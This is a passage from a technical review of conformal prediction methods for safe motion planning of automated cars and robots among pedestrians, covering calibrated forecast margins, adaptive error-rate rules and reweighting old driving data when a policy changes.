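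Chen and colleagues lower the thresholds until the network accepts every manoeuvre that drivers made in a held-out set. This is a small scenario program, so the convex theorem bounds how often a new driver will leave the accepted set. With 23,919 held-out pieces, the bound is 0.103% at 99% confidence. On separate data, drivers left the accepted set in 0.05% of cases.

An appendix calibrates the same network by conformal prediction, using the same number of pieces. The miss rate is 0.127%, against a target of 0.1%. This version treats each manoeuvre separately, so it has few examples of the rare ones. At a target miss rate of 1%, the allowance for error ranged from 0.147 to 0.995 across manoeuvres. With an allowance of 0.995, the planner treats a manoeuvre as possible even when the network gives it a score of only 0.005.

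Chen and colleagues chose to have the network forecast all three seconds at once from the traffic at the moment of prediction. A model that predicted one instant at a time would need the automated car's movements in the meantime as input, so prediction and planning would depend on each other. The forecast can therefore reflect drivers' responses to where the car is now, but not to what it is about to do. The guarantee also assumes that the recordings are a reasonable sample of how people drive, but the drivers recorded on Highway 101 were responding to one another, not to this planner.

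The car had 7 frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions in 1,000 simulated 20-second trials with three to seven other vehicles. The simulated drivers chose at random among manoeuvres that the network predicted as possible, so wrong predictions did not cause these crashes. Almost all of them happened when other vehicles boxed the car in and left it no safe plan.

### A forecast with a margin for every step

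Two years later, Lindemann and colleagues replaced the set of manoeuvres with a single forecast and a calibrated distance around it. At time t, their network predicts where each pedestrian will be at every later time τ. The score for one calibration episode is the error of that forecast:

s(τ|t) = ‖y(τ) − ŷ(τ|t)‖.

With several pedestrians, the score can be the largest of their prediction errors. Each pair of times t and τ has its own margin r(τ|t), because forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

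Safety over an episode of T steps requires all T margins to hold. The 2022 method uses the union bound, which also justified splitting the 5% among 20 candidate policies, and gives each margin an equal share α/T of the permitted failure probability. If α is 5% and T is 20, each margin may fail in 0.25% of episodes. With 2,000 calibration episodes, each margin is then set at the 1,996th smallest error, instead of the 1,901st without the split. With fewer than 399 episodes, the margin would be infinite.

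The planner then looks for the cheapest plan that satisfies, for each of the next H steps,

‖x(τ) − ŷ(τ|t)‖ ≥ d + r(τ|t),

where d is the distance that the engineers require between car and pedestrian. (The method also accepts other safety requirements, if a small movement of the pedestrian changes them only by a limited amount. A factor L for that limit then multiplies r.) The car uses model predictive control, so it replans after every step.

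The proof applies the triangle inequality one step at a time. Each plan puts the car's next position at least d + r(t+1|t) from the pedestrian's predicted next position, and the car reaches its planned position before it plans again. With probability at least 1−α, the prediction errors stay within all T one-step margins, so the car stays at least d from the pedestrian throughout the episode.

This argument does not depend on the margins for two or more steps ahead. They are useful because they make the car less likely to head somewhere it cannot safely leave.

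A car could also fix its entire plan at the start, with the same guarantee, but it would then need the large margins that distant forecasts require. In a test with a simulated robot, replanning lowered the quantity that the planner minimizes from an average of 414 per trip to 367.

The theorem has two conditions that calibration cannot guarantee. The first is that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. Lindemann and colleagues wrote in their 2024 survey that ensuring this in general is an open problem. The second is the assumption, described earlier, that the car's actions do not affect the pedestrians' paths. According to the 2022 paper, this assumption may fail when a robot comes too close to someone, but the limitation is acceptable because planners that do model interaction had not produced quantifiable safety guarantees.

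### Testing among recorded pedestrians

Both of the 2022 experiments use simulated pedestrians. In the first, a robot passes three people whose movements come from ORCA, a widely used rule for keeping simulated people from colliding with one another. The researchers generated 4,500 episodes and used 2,000 to train the predictor, 2,000 to calibrate it and 500 to test it. The horizon was 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Everyone stayed within the margins at every step in 498 of the 500 test episodes, or 99.6%, against a target of 95%.

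The second experiment puts a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car drives for 30 seconds and plans twice a second, for 60 steps in total. With only 1,500 calibration episodes, dividing the 5% among 60 steps would have made every margin equal to the largest error in the calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues divided it among 30 steps instead, so the margins are valid together for 15 seconds. They also made two practical changes. For each look-ahead time, they used the smallest of the margins calculated at different moments, and they let the planner violate the distance requirement, with a penalty, when it would otherwise find no plan.

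The car broke the requirement in 1 of 100 test runs, which is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence, by the Clopper–Pearson method, that the true rate is below 5%. The one-step margins held in 99.985% of cases, above the 99.83% required by the theory. These results are good, but the theorem covers neither practical change, so they are evidence about the planner more than confirmation of the theorem.

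The pedestrians in both tests followed paths that the simulator had generated beforehand, so the assumption of independence was true by design. Coverage was high, but neither test measured it when the assumption was false.

### Tighter margins and more complicated tasks

Adding up the risks of separate steps makes the margins wider than necessary, as it did for the scenario planners. The 2024 survey describes an alternative that gives each episode a single score. The engineers rescale the errors at each step, for example by the largest error at that step in a separate small dataset, and use the largest rescaled error in the episode as its score. One quantile of these scores then covers all steps together, so α doesn't have to be divided among them.

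Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods over 500 repetitions, each with 596 calibration episodes, 20 steps and a coverage target of 95%. Average coverage was 99.4% with the union bound and 94.6% with the single score. The single score gives the car more room to move, but it removes the union bound's unplanned extra margin, which could have absorbed a mild reaction by the pedestrians.

In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali and colleagues calibrate predictions of other vehicles' actions instead of their positions. According to *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the method then calculates everywhere each vehicle could reach with those actions and treats this region as an obstacle that grows over time. Huang, Ji and colleagues say their own method differs from such methods because it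 considers how the planner's output affects other people's paths.

Yu and colleagues extended the approach to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always stay out of this area" or "visit that place within a minute". The planner treats an elementary requirement as met only if it is met for every position inside the pedestrian's margin, and combines the results as the task's formula specifies. All the margins hold simultaneously with probability at least 1−α, so the robot completes the whole task with at least that probability.

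The paths of the other agents still have to come from a distribution that the robot doesn't influence, which is hard to believe for some of these tasks. One example in the 2024 survey is a system that must repeatedly track another agent. If a robot follows a person at close range, the person is very likely to react to it.

### The argument from caution

The 2024 survey takes up the problem of reactions directly. It writes the pedestrian's movement as

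y(t+1) = f(y(t), ν(t)) + g(y(t), x(t)),

where ν is the pedestrian's random intention and g is the effect of the car's position x, such as a tendency to step away from it. Like the 2022 paper, the survey argues that a cautious car hardly disturbs pedestrians, so g is usually small when the safety requirement imposes conservative margins. In such situations, the authors "do not expect our control guarantees to degrade dramatically". They also cite a lower bound on coverage that falls as the distributions with and without the reaction move apart, a kind of correction that a later section covers.

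The argument is sound if people ignore a car beyond some distance and the car stays beyond it. The space between car and pedestrian has two parts. Engineers choose the required distance d and can make it as large as they like, but calibration sets the margin r and is designed to make it no larger than the data require. Prediction errors are small on recordings of undisturbed pedestrians, so r is small too. In the 2022 robot experiment, the researchers set d to zero for illustration, so the calibrated margin provided all of the clearance.

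How small g must be depends on how the forecast errors are spread. If the errors without any reaction are spread evenly from 0 to 0.556 metres, a margin of 0.5 metres covers 90% of them. A reaction that adds 5 centimetres to every error lowers coverage to 81%. If the car instead pushes the pedestrian one centimetre further off course at each step, the push reaches 20 centimetres after 20 steps, and a forecast made at the start stays within the margin in 54% of episodes.

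Replanning helps considerably, because only the latest centimetre then counts as an error. But the planner also relies on one-step margins, which can be much smaller than half a metre, so a centimetre may be a large part of them.

Elsewhere, the same survey treats a very similar loop as invalidating the guarantee. A camera's errors depend on where the car is, and the car's position depends on its control inputs. If engineers calibrate the camera's errors and the controller then acts on the result, the car visits different places and the errors change. The survey concludes that the calibrated region "is not valid anymore". It proposes calibrating separately at each point of a grid of states and assuming a limit on how fast the errors can change between points.

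One could treat pedestrians the same way, by calibrating for every combination of the car's state and theirs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues mention a method that divides the joint state space like this, and object that its data requirements grow exponentially. Describing the position and velocity of one car and one pedestrian on a flat street takes eight numbers. With ten grid values for each number, there are 100 million combinations, and each would need at least 9 episodes for a finite margin at 90% coverage.

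### Evidence that people respond

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described how a cautious robot can stop in a dense crowd because every way forward looks unsafe. They argued that better forecasts of individual people would not solve this, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. A robot that expects no one to make room may find no path even where a person would walk through easily.

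The 2022 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that frequent replanning can ease it. The argument from caution runs into difficulty because a distance large enough to avoid disturbing anyone may also block every path for the robot. The theorem's guarantee would then not apply, because it assumes a feasible plan. Trautman and Krause's work is evidence that people's responses matter for movement, but it does not measure how often people move outside a calibrated margin.

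In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) had a car plan its actions using a learned model of how a human driver would react to them. The car found ways to change what the driver did, such as merging in front of people to slow them down and backing up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. In a user study, people's driving changed in the intended ways.

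This is direct evidence that drivers respond to an automated car, but that car was designed to provoke a response. A planner that keeps its distance would presumably provoke less of one. The study did not calibrate a margin, so it does not show how much such responses would reduce coverage.

### Forecasts that look good on recordings

A larger body of work compares two ways of testing forecasts. In an *open-loop* test, researchers compare the forecasts with recordings, where everyone's path is already fixed. In a *closed-loop* test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive, usually in a simulator, and the traffic may respond. If the traffic's responses didn't matter, one might expect the predictor that does best on recordings to support the best driving.

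In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors in a simulator of dense urban traffic. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity rule to large neural networks. They paired each predictor with two planners, a simple one and one that accounts for uncertainty and interaction, and ran 50 scenarios per experiment. They scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness.

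The predictors' accuracy on recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner, the car even seemed to drive better when the predictor was less accurate, a result that Tran and colleagues reject as implausible. Accuracy measured while the car was driving correlated strongly with the score for both planners. The researchers attribute most of the discrepancy (77.0% for the simple planner and 70.3% for the other) to a "dynamics gap": a forecast changes how the car drives, which changes how others behave and therefore whether the forecast comes true.

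These percentages are changes in a correlation coefficient across a handful of predictors, and they don't divide the discrepancy into separate causes. They overlap, since for the simple planner, allowing for several possible futures also closes 70% of the discrepancy by the same measure. The dynamics gap also includes more than reactions. A car that brakes earlier than the recorded car did will meet different situations, and forecasts may be harder in those situations even if nobody responds to the car.

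Computing time also matters. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule scored 0.753 with the sophisticated planner, while a neural network that took 24 times as long scored 0.637. Tran and colleagues conclude that a predictor's speed and accuracy together determine how well it serves the car. Their results therefore suggest that a margin calibrated on recordings could fail in live traffic, but they do not show that one did.

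Later comparisons confirm the discrepancy but do not settle its cause. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found that higher accuracy on recordings does not always lead to better driving, and that models with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes drive as well or better. They emphasise whether forecasts stay consistent from one moment to the next and whether a predictor suits its planner, and neither explanation requires anyone to react to the car. Tran and colleagues had earlier found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance.

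*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for driving through highway work zones, tested two planners in a simulator that responds to their actions. Their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02, but one made more progress by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. A recording can't show this difference, because it fixes how far the car travels. Aggressive driving is also the most likely to make other people react. But the test measures progress and infractions, which may change for many reasons while coverage stays the same.

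### Coverage measured in a reacting crowd

Huang and colleagues come closest to testing the 2022 method among people who respond. In their simulation, a robot crosses a space with ten people who use ORCA to avoid one another and the robot. One version of the robot uses fixed margins calibrated on simulated crowds without a robot, as in the 2022 method. Another recalculates its margins while driving, from fresh simulations in which people respond to its latest plan. (A later section describes this procedure.)

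Each forecast covers five steps, or 1.25 seconds, and each step's margin is allowed to fail up to 5% of the time. By the union bound, a person should stay within all five margins at least 75% of the time. The researchers ran 100 trips with a robot that carried out five steps before replanning and 100 with a robot that replanned after every step. The 75% lower bound applies only to the first robot.

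| Margins | Steps before replanning | Average coverage | Trips without collision | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, calibrated without the robot | 5 | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Recalculated with the robot | 5 | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |
| Fixed, calibrated without the robot | 1 | 82% | 100% | 11.3 s |
| Recalculated with the robot | 1 | 90% | 97% | 11.3 s |

The fixed margins covered people's movements 8 percentage points less often in both settings. This did not break the guarantee, since 85% coverage is still well above the guaranteed 75%. The union bound had enough slack to absorb the difference, but a single-score margin designed for 93% would have had none.

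Huang and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to calibration data that leave out the interaction between people and robot. That is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. The recalculated margins account for the robot's plan and also adapt to where people are standing at that moment, whereas the fixed margins are the same in open space and in a tight group. One could separate the two effects by recalculating the margins from simulations in which people ignore the robot. The recalculated margins also had an advantage they wouldn't have on a street, because the people in the simulations used to calculate them followed the same rule as the people the robot met.

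Lower coverage did not lead to more collisions. One likely reason is that people who follow ORCA step out of the robot's way, so even when they leave the margin, they move in a direction that makes a collision less likely. The robots with fixed margins completed slightly more trips safely, but a difference of one to three trips in 100 is too small to mean much.

The loss is also far smaller than in the car-and-pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, where coverage fell from a target of 90% to nearly zero. The predictors probably account for much of the difference. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used one fixed forecast for the whole episode, so the car's effect could build up from step to step. The predictor in the crowd simulation made new forecasts from the latest positions of the people and the robot, each covering only the next 1.25 seconds. Both studies used simulated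 people, so the strength of their reactions depended on how they were programmed.

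## Correcting the margin during operation, 2021 to 2026

A margin calibrated on recordings stays the same even if it fits the street poorly. An engineer could instead have the car adjust the margin as it drives, widening it when pedestrians leave it too often and narrowing it when they hardly ever do. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gave a precise rule for this adjustment, with a proof. The rule was meant for data that drift, such as stock prices. Robotics researchers adopted it within about a year because the proof assumes nothing about where the data come from and therefore also covers people who react to the car.

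### One number, adjusted after every step

The rule keeps a working error level α_t alongside the target α. At step t, the margin is the value that a fraction 1−α_t of past scores stay within. If the pedestrian leaves the margin, the step is a miss and err_t = 1. Otherwise it is a hit and err_t = 0. The rule then sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen hits cancel one miss. If the working level falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, and if it rises above 1, the rule allows no margin at all and every outcome counts as a miss.

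The bound on the average error takes only a few lines. Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The average can therefore be far from the target only if the working level has moved a long way, which it can't do. Below 0 nobody can leave the infinite margin, so the next update goes up. Above 1 every step is a miss, so the next update goes down. No single update is larger than γ, so the working level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. It follows that

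|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ) / (γT).

For α = α_1 = 5%, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points, so this bound allows an average error of up to 14.6%. The bound is this large because it also limits how far the average error can fall below 5%. The same proof limits the excess above 5% to (α_1 + γ)/(γT), or 0.6 percentage points, so a car that starts with a working level of 5% can't average more than 5.6%. A car that starts with a working level of 95% could reach 14.6%.

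This derivation uses no probability, so the average would obey the bound even if pedestrians knew the margin and chose each step to defeat it. The bound therefore also covers their ordinary, milder reactions to the car. However, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, this is a weaker kind of guarantee than split conformal prediction gives, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

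### Five seconds without a margin

Suppose the car makes ten forecasts a second and waits at the crossing for 94.5 seconds while a pedestrian stands still. Every forecast is exactly right, so all 945 scores are zero, every step is a hit, and the working level climbs from 5% to 52%. Then the car creeps forward and the pedestrian starts to move, which makes every forecast at least slightly wrong. The margin is now about the 48th percentile of past scores, which is zero, so every step is a miss. It takes 50 misses to bring the working level back down to about 5%, where the few non-zero scores begin to affect the margin. Until then, the margin stays at zero.

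The pedestrian therefore spends five seconds outside the margin. The rule misses on 50 of 995 steps, or 5.0%, so it meets its target even though all the misses occur in the only part of the encounter that matters.

A larger step size shortens such a run of errors, but Gibbs and Candès warn that it can make the margin swing between too small and too large. They used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. A rule can also meet the average error target while ignoring the data. If it used an infinite margin on nineteen of every twenty steps and no margin on the twentieth, the number of misses would never exceed 5% of the steps by more than one.

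*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the error rate over every stretch of W consecutive steps, but the bound is loose for short stretches. The paper's rule adjusts the margin directly instead of the error level. The bound is α + (B+η)/(ηW), where α is the target error rate, B the largest possible score and η the step size. The paper uses a step size of about a tenth of the largest score, which makes the second term 11/W. With a target of 10%, the bound is above 100% for any stretch of up to 12 steps. It takes 110 steps, or 11 seconds at ten steps a second, for the bound to fall to 20%.

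Gibbs and Candès tested their rule over much longer periods. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over stretches of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target under their rule, but under a fixed calibration it strayed far from the target for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is good evidence that the rule can follow a drifting distribution over long periods, but not that it can do so in the few seconds a pedestrian takes to cross.

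### Planning with a margin that moves

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, by Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, puts the rule into a model predictive controller. The planner can check a forecast for τ steps ahead only τ steps later, so it keeps a separate working level for each look-ahead time and updates each level with the forecasts whose target time has just arrived. As with fixed margins, the only margins the proof uses are those for one step ahead. If the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, the probability of keeping the required distance, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − α − (α_1+γ)/(γT). This holds whether or not the other agents react to the robot, because the proof relies only on feasibility and the bound by Gibbs and Candès.

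Feasibility is harder to ensure than with a fixed margin, because the proof of the bound requires an infinite margin when the working level falls below 0, and no plan can satisfy an infinite margin. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the margin at the largest prediction error physically possible in one step, which is finite because an obstacle's acceleration is limited. If the cap is correct, no prediction error can exceed it, so the proof still holds with the cap in place of the infinite margin.

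*When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts a margin for the errors of a learned model of the robot's surroundings, but estimates the margin's cap from earlier episodes. This estimate assumes that the new episode is exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the method depends on exchangeability again just when the errors have grown beyond any in the calibration set.

Dixit and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated drone that dodges a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each target. With a target of 2.5%, the planner found feasible plans in 84% of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. With a target of 5%, it found feasible plans in 81% of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. A planner that assumed errors follow a bell curve found feasible plans in about 97% of runs, and the drone never hit the frisbee in those runs. The researchers attribute the difference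 to sudden changes in the margin when the step size is too large. The theorem doesn't apply to runs without a feasible plan. Because a frisbee doesn't react to a drone, the experiment shows how the planner performs when forecasts are poor, but not when other agents react to it.

Their planner also compares each delayed error with the current margin, which may differ from the one in use when the planner made the forecast. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots in crowds, stores the margin with every forecast and uses the stored value to decide whether the forecast was a hit. Its margin also becomes infinite after enough misses.

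The margins so far are circles (or spheres) that can only grow or shrink. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) also changes their shape. If people start swerving mostly to the left, a circle large enough to cover the swerves wastes space on the right. AdaptNC periodically fits a polygon around the densest 90% of recent errors and adjusts its size at every step. It sets the size using a method from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), which runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The old working level no longer applies when the shape changes, so AdaptNC replays recent observations with the new shape to find a suitable level.

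One of its three tests simulates eight agents that avoid one another and take increasingly distant neighbours into account as the run goes on. The target was 90% coverage over 6,000 steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Coverage | Average area of region |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, fixed | 3.0% | 0.7 m² |
| Adaptive size, several step sizes | 80.0% | 52.7 m² |
| AdaptNC without replay | 87.9% | 73.5 m² |
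| AdaptNC | 91.6% | 43.6 m² |

The fixed margin failed almost completely, and AdaptNC had the best coverage and area of the adaptive methods. But across the three tests, about a quarter of AdaptNC's regions were infinite, compared with about a fifth for the method that adapts only the size. If about a quarter were also infinite in this test, AdaptNC's finite regions covered the agents about 89% of the time.

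Tumu and colleagues call the shift in this test policy-induced, but it comes from a change in the observed agents' own policy. No robot uses the regions to steer, so nobody reacts to them. The paper's proof of long-run coverage for a single step size also requires changes in shape to become small over time, which may not happen if people keep responding to each new margin.

They don't regard the infinite regions as a critical safety problem, because the system can switch to a safe fallback controller until its forecasts recover. This requires that a safe fallback exist.

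### What the system can fall back on

A planner could also skip the margin and adjust its own caution. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the planner a setting λ that runs from cautious to aggressive, and measure a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 after each decision. The update has the same form as before:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the tolerated average loss. The advantage is that a bad forecast has no effect unless it leads to a bad decision. If a pedestrian far behind the robot turns unexpectedly, a prediction margin grows and may block the robot's way, while λ stays where it was.

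The proof needs a replacement for the infinite margin, and Lekeufack and colleagues introduce a condition for this purpose. The planner's decisions are *eventually safe* if there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most some ε_safe ≤ ε. This has to hold whatever the other agents do. The average loss after t steps (for t of at least K) is then at most

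ε + [(λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K] / t.

The derivation again sums the updates. Once λ has been below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is within the target, so λ can't end up lower than it was K steps earlier. A car that makes ten decisions a second and needs two seconds to brake has K = 20. The bound then allows up to 20 extra maximum-size losses, which adds two percentage points to the allowed average loss over 1,000 steps.

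Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method with a robot that had to cross a busy area among pedestrians recorded on video. Here λ was the weight the planner gave to staying away from people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres to the nearest person. The table shows some of the runs, all in the same scene.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
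|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | yes |
| Adaptive margin, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | yes |
| Adaptive λ, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | yes |
| Adaptive λ, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | no |

With a large enough step size, the robot crossed faster using the adaptive λ than using the adaptive margin, and it did so without a collision. But even the robot that ignored people met the 2-metre target, because it was far from everyone most of the time. Since the target is an average, a planner can meet it and still run into someone.

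The pedestrians were recorded and could not react to the robot, which also affected its fallback of stopping. When an adaptive margin became so large that the robot had to stop, the recorded pedestrians sometimes walked into the robot. Pedestrians who could see it would presumably have walked around it.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues use a version of the condition for switching between two driving policies, a fast one and a safe one. They require the forecasts' error rate to fall below the target if the margin stays large for long enough, which they say a robot can achieve by slowing down, because this makes its surroundings easier to predict. The condition is much harder to meet for collision avoidance than for coverage alone. Coverage is easy because the scores have a maximum, so a margin above that maximum has no misses whatever the robot does.

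Their highway simulation illustrates the difference. The car shares four lanes with 50 others and can't drive slower than 20 metres per second, so it can never stop. Each run lasts 40 seconds or until a collision. With speeds of up to 50 metres per second, well outside the training range, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching policy 34.9 seconds. Some of the switching policy's runs still ended in a crash, since its average was below 40 seconds. The researchers also trained policies that received the margin as an input and could learn when to be careful. The main one lasted only 20.1 seconds, possibly because large margins were rare in its training.

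In their other experiment, a four-legged robot slows down when its camera is likely to lose track of its position. Slowing down is a dependable fallback there because the floor and walls don't react to the robot's speed.

An autonomous system among people has a fallback if acting more cautiously makes them easier to predict or avoid. This holds in the invented example, where no pedestrian strays outside the margin when it is set to 2 metres. Drivers, however, may cut into any gap that opens up, so a car that leaves more room may meet more sudden manoeuvres. Braking hard to avoid a collision may also cause one. Most of the collisions in the highway simulations by Chen and colleagues were from behind.

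Taken literally, the condition rules out every behaviour on a public road, because it must hold for every possible sequence of events and a determined person can always run into a stationary car. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision "is not guaranteed" to exist in general, and that establishing one requires knowledge of the particular problem. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) adopts the same condition for robots that move among other agents, and its bound on the average loss depends on the condition in the same way.

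The engineers therefore still need an assumption about how people respond to the car, but only when it follows one cautious policy, rather than every possible policy. They can test that policy by counting failures, as with any fixed policy. The tests must start where the fallback would start, with the car already too close to someone, because a car that is safe when it drives cautiously from the start may not be safe when it becomes cautious halfway through an encounter.

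### Learning from errors or from a simulator

All these rules correct the margin only after an error. Huang, Ji and colleagues object that a robot would need a long warm-up among real people before the average miss rate became meaningful, and their crowd simulations support this. A trip took about 12 seconds, or roughly 50 steps. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the bound by Gibbs and Candès permits 8 misses in 50 steps, or 16%. When only five people were present, there were few errors from which to adjust an adaptive margin, and a notable number of trips fell below the 75% coverage that the researchers required.

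Their alternative, called *interaction-aware conformal prediction*, looks for the errors in a simulator before the robot moves:

1. The planner makes a first plan as if the forecasts were perfect.
2. A simulator runs several episodes in which people respond to that plan.
3. The forecast errors in those episodes give new margins.
4. The planner makes a new plan with these margins, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until plan and margins stop changing.

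In the crowd of ten described earlier, Huang, Ji and colleagues also tested an adaptive margin that kept the average guarantee. When the robots replanned every five steps, the adaptive margin's coverage was 91%, against 93% for their own method, and both robots completed the same number of trips without a collision. When the robots replanned every step, the adaptive margin had higher coverage (96% against 90%), but its robot took 13.0 seconds to arrive, against 11.3 with their method. On this evidence, the simulator makes the robot faster and its coverage steadier, but does not clearly make it safer.

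The guarantee for the simulated approach is also weak in these experiments. If the cycle has converged and the plan is feasible, the probability of avoiding everyone over the forecast horizon is at least 1 − α × (number of people) × (number of steps). With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this lower bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would require α = 0.001. One round of simulation worked about as well as ten. The researchers attribute this to the test crowd following the same behaviour rule as the simulator, and they expect real crowds to need more rounds.

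Learning from errors has the advantage of needing no such rule. In the example of the invented pedestrians, their reactions reduced coverage to 51% when the engineers cut the margin from 2 metres to 0.5 at once. Suppose the car instead lowers its margin by 0.5 centimetres after every episode without a miss and raises it by 4.5 centimetres after a miss, which corresponds to a target miss rate of 10%. It then drives about 226 episodes without a miss, until the margin reaches 0.87 metres. After that, the margin settles around 0.8 metres, where it covers 90% of pedestrians as they behave at that margin. The car finds this margin without a model of how pedestrians react, and no group of pedestrians faces an error rate close to 49% along the way.

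This works because the invented reaction grows gradually. Suppose instead that people stay within half a metre of the forecast when the margin is at least 0.6 metres, and bolt in a random direction when it is smaller. The margin would shrink with each hit until it fell below 0.6 metres, then grow by 4.5 centimetres when someone bolted. Nine more hits would bring it below 0.6 metres again. For as long as the car was in service, one episode in ten would end with a person bolting, and the average error would be exactly 10%.

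An adaptive rule keeps reducing its margin until it produces errors at the target rate, so engineers have to choose a type of error that is tolerable at that rate. For example, a pedestrian straying a few centimetres outside a one-step margin is harmless if the required distance is generous and the car can still brake. If the error is a collision, the target has to be close to zero, and the rule has almost no information for adjusting the margin before the first collision.

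## Reusing data from an earlier policy, 2019 to 2026

Engineers who want to change a car's policy often have thousands of episodes recorded under the old one. Collecting as many under the new policy takes time and exposes people to an untested car, so it would help to reuse the old recordings, which engineers can do in two ways. If they can calculate how much more or less often each recorded episode would happen under the new policy, they can weight the episodes accordingly. If they know only that the change stays below some limit, they can widen the margin to cover any change within that limit.

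### Weighting the old episodes

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended split conformal prediction to data whose distribution changes in a known way. Each calibration episode i gets a weight wᵢ, its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that episode under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The engineers sort the scores as before, but now each score counts for a share

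wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the new episode. The margin is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the bottom, reach 1−α. If the shares of all N scores together fall short of 1−α, the margin is infinite. With equal weights, every share is 1/(N+1) and the method reduces to the ordinary rule.

The proof changes only in how likely each episode is to be the new one. Suppose we see all N+1 episodes but don't know which is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. If the new episode comes from a different distribution, the probability that it is episode i is proportional to wᵢ, and the proof uses these probabilities in place of equal ones.

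The 2019 paper is mainly about *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. For example, a crossing near a new school has more children than before, but each child walks as children did in the recordings. A policy change is harder to handle because it alters what happens after the car makes its prediction.

The invented pedestrians from the first section show how weighting works. Suppose the old policy chooses at random at each crossing, holding back in 80% of episodes and creeping forward in 20%. When the car holds back, people's deviations are spread evenly from 0 to 0.56 metres (as they were at r = 2), and when it creeps, from 0 to 0.97 metres (as at r = 0.5). The new policy will creep half the time, so a recorded creeping episode has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a recorded holding episode 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With plenty of data, ordinary calibration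 gives a margin of 0.55 metres, which would cover only 77% of people under the new policy. Weighted calibration gives 0.78 metres and covers 90%, without requiring a model of how pedestrians respond to a creeping car.

They could also discard some episodes. Out of 100 recordings, they could keep all 20 with a creeping car and a random quarter of the other 80, which leaves 20 of each kind, the same even split the new policy would produce. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, build a method on this kind of selection, intended for medicine and online recommendations. They also show that it doesn't work to draw an action from the new policy for each recording and keep the recording only if the actions match. In the example, this would keep about 10 creeping and 40 holding episodes, so the car would still creep in only 20% of them.

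### Why the pedestrians' response cancels

A real encounter involves many decisions, not just one. At each step t, the car chooses its action u(t) with probability π(u(t) | h(t)), where h(t) is everything recorded up to then. The pedestrian then moves to y(t+1) with some unknown probability q(y(t+1) | h(t), u(t)), which contains the whole reaction. The probability of a complete episode is the probability of its starting situation multiplied by all these terms:

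p(start) × Π π(u(t) | h(t)) × q(y(t+1) | h(t), u(t)).

Dividing this expression for the new policy by the same expression for the old one removes p(start) and every q, because they are the same in both. What remains is

w = Π π_new(u(t) | h(t)) / π_old(u(t) | h(t)).

The other agents' unknown response cancels out of the weight, however strong or abrupt it is. The weight depends only on how likely each policy was to choose the actions the car took, and engineers who wrote both policies can look up those probabilities.

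The cancellation requires people to respond only to what the car does, not to which policy it runs. If pedestrians recognise the car model and have heard that its new software always brakes, they will step out in front of it even when it moves exactly as before. Then q differs between the policies and stays in the ratio.

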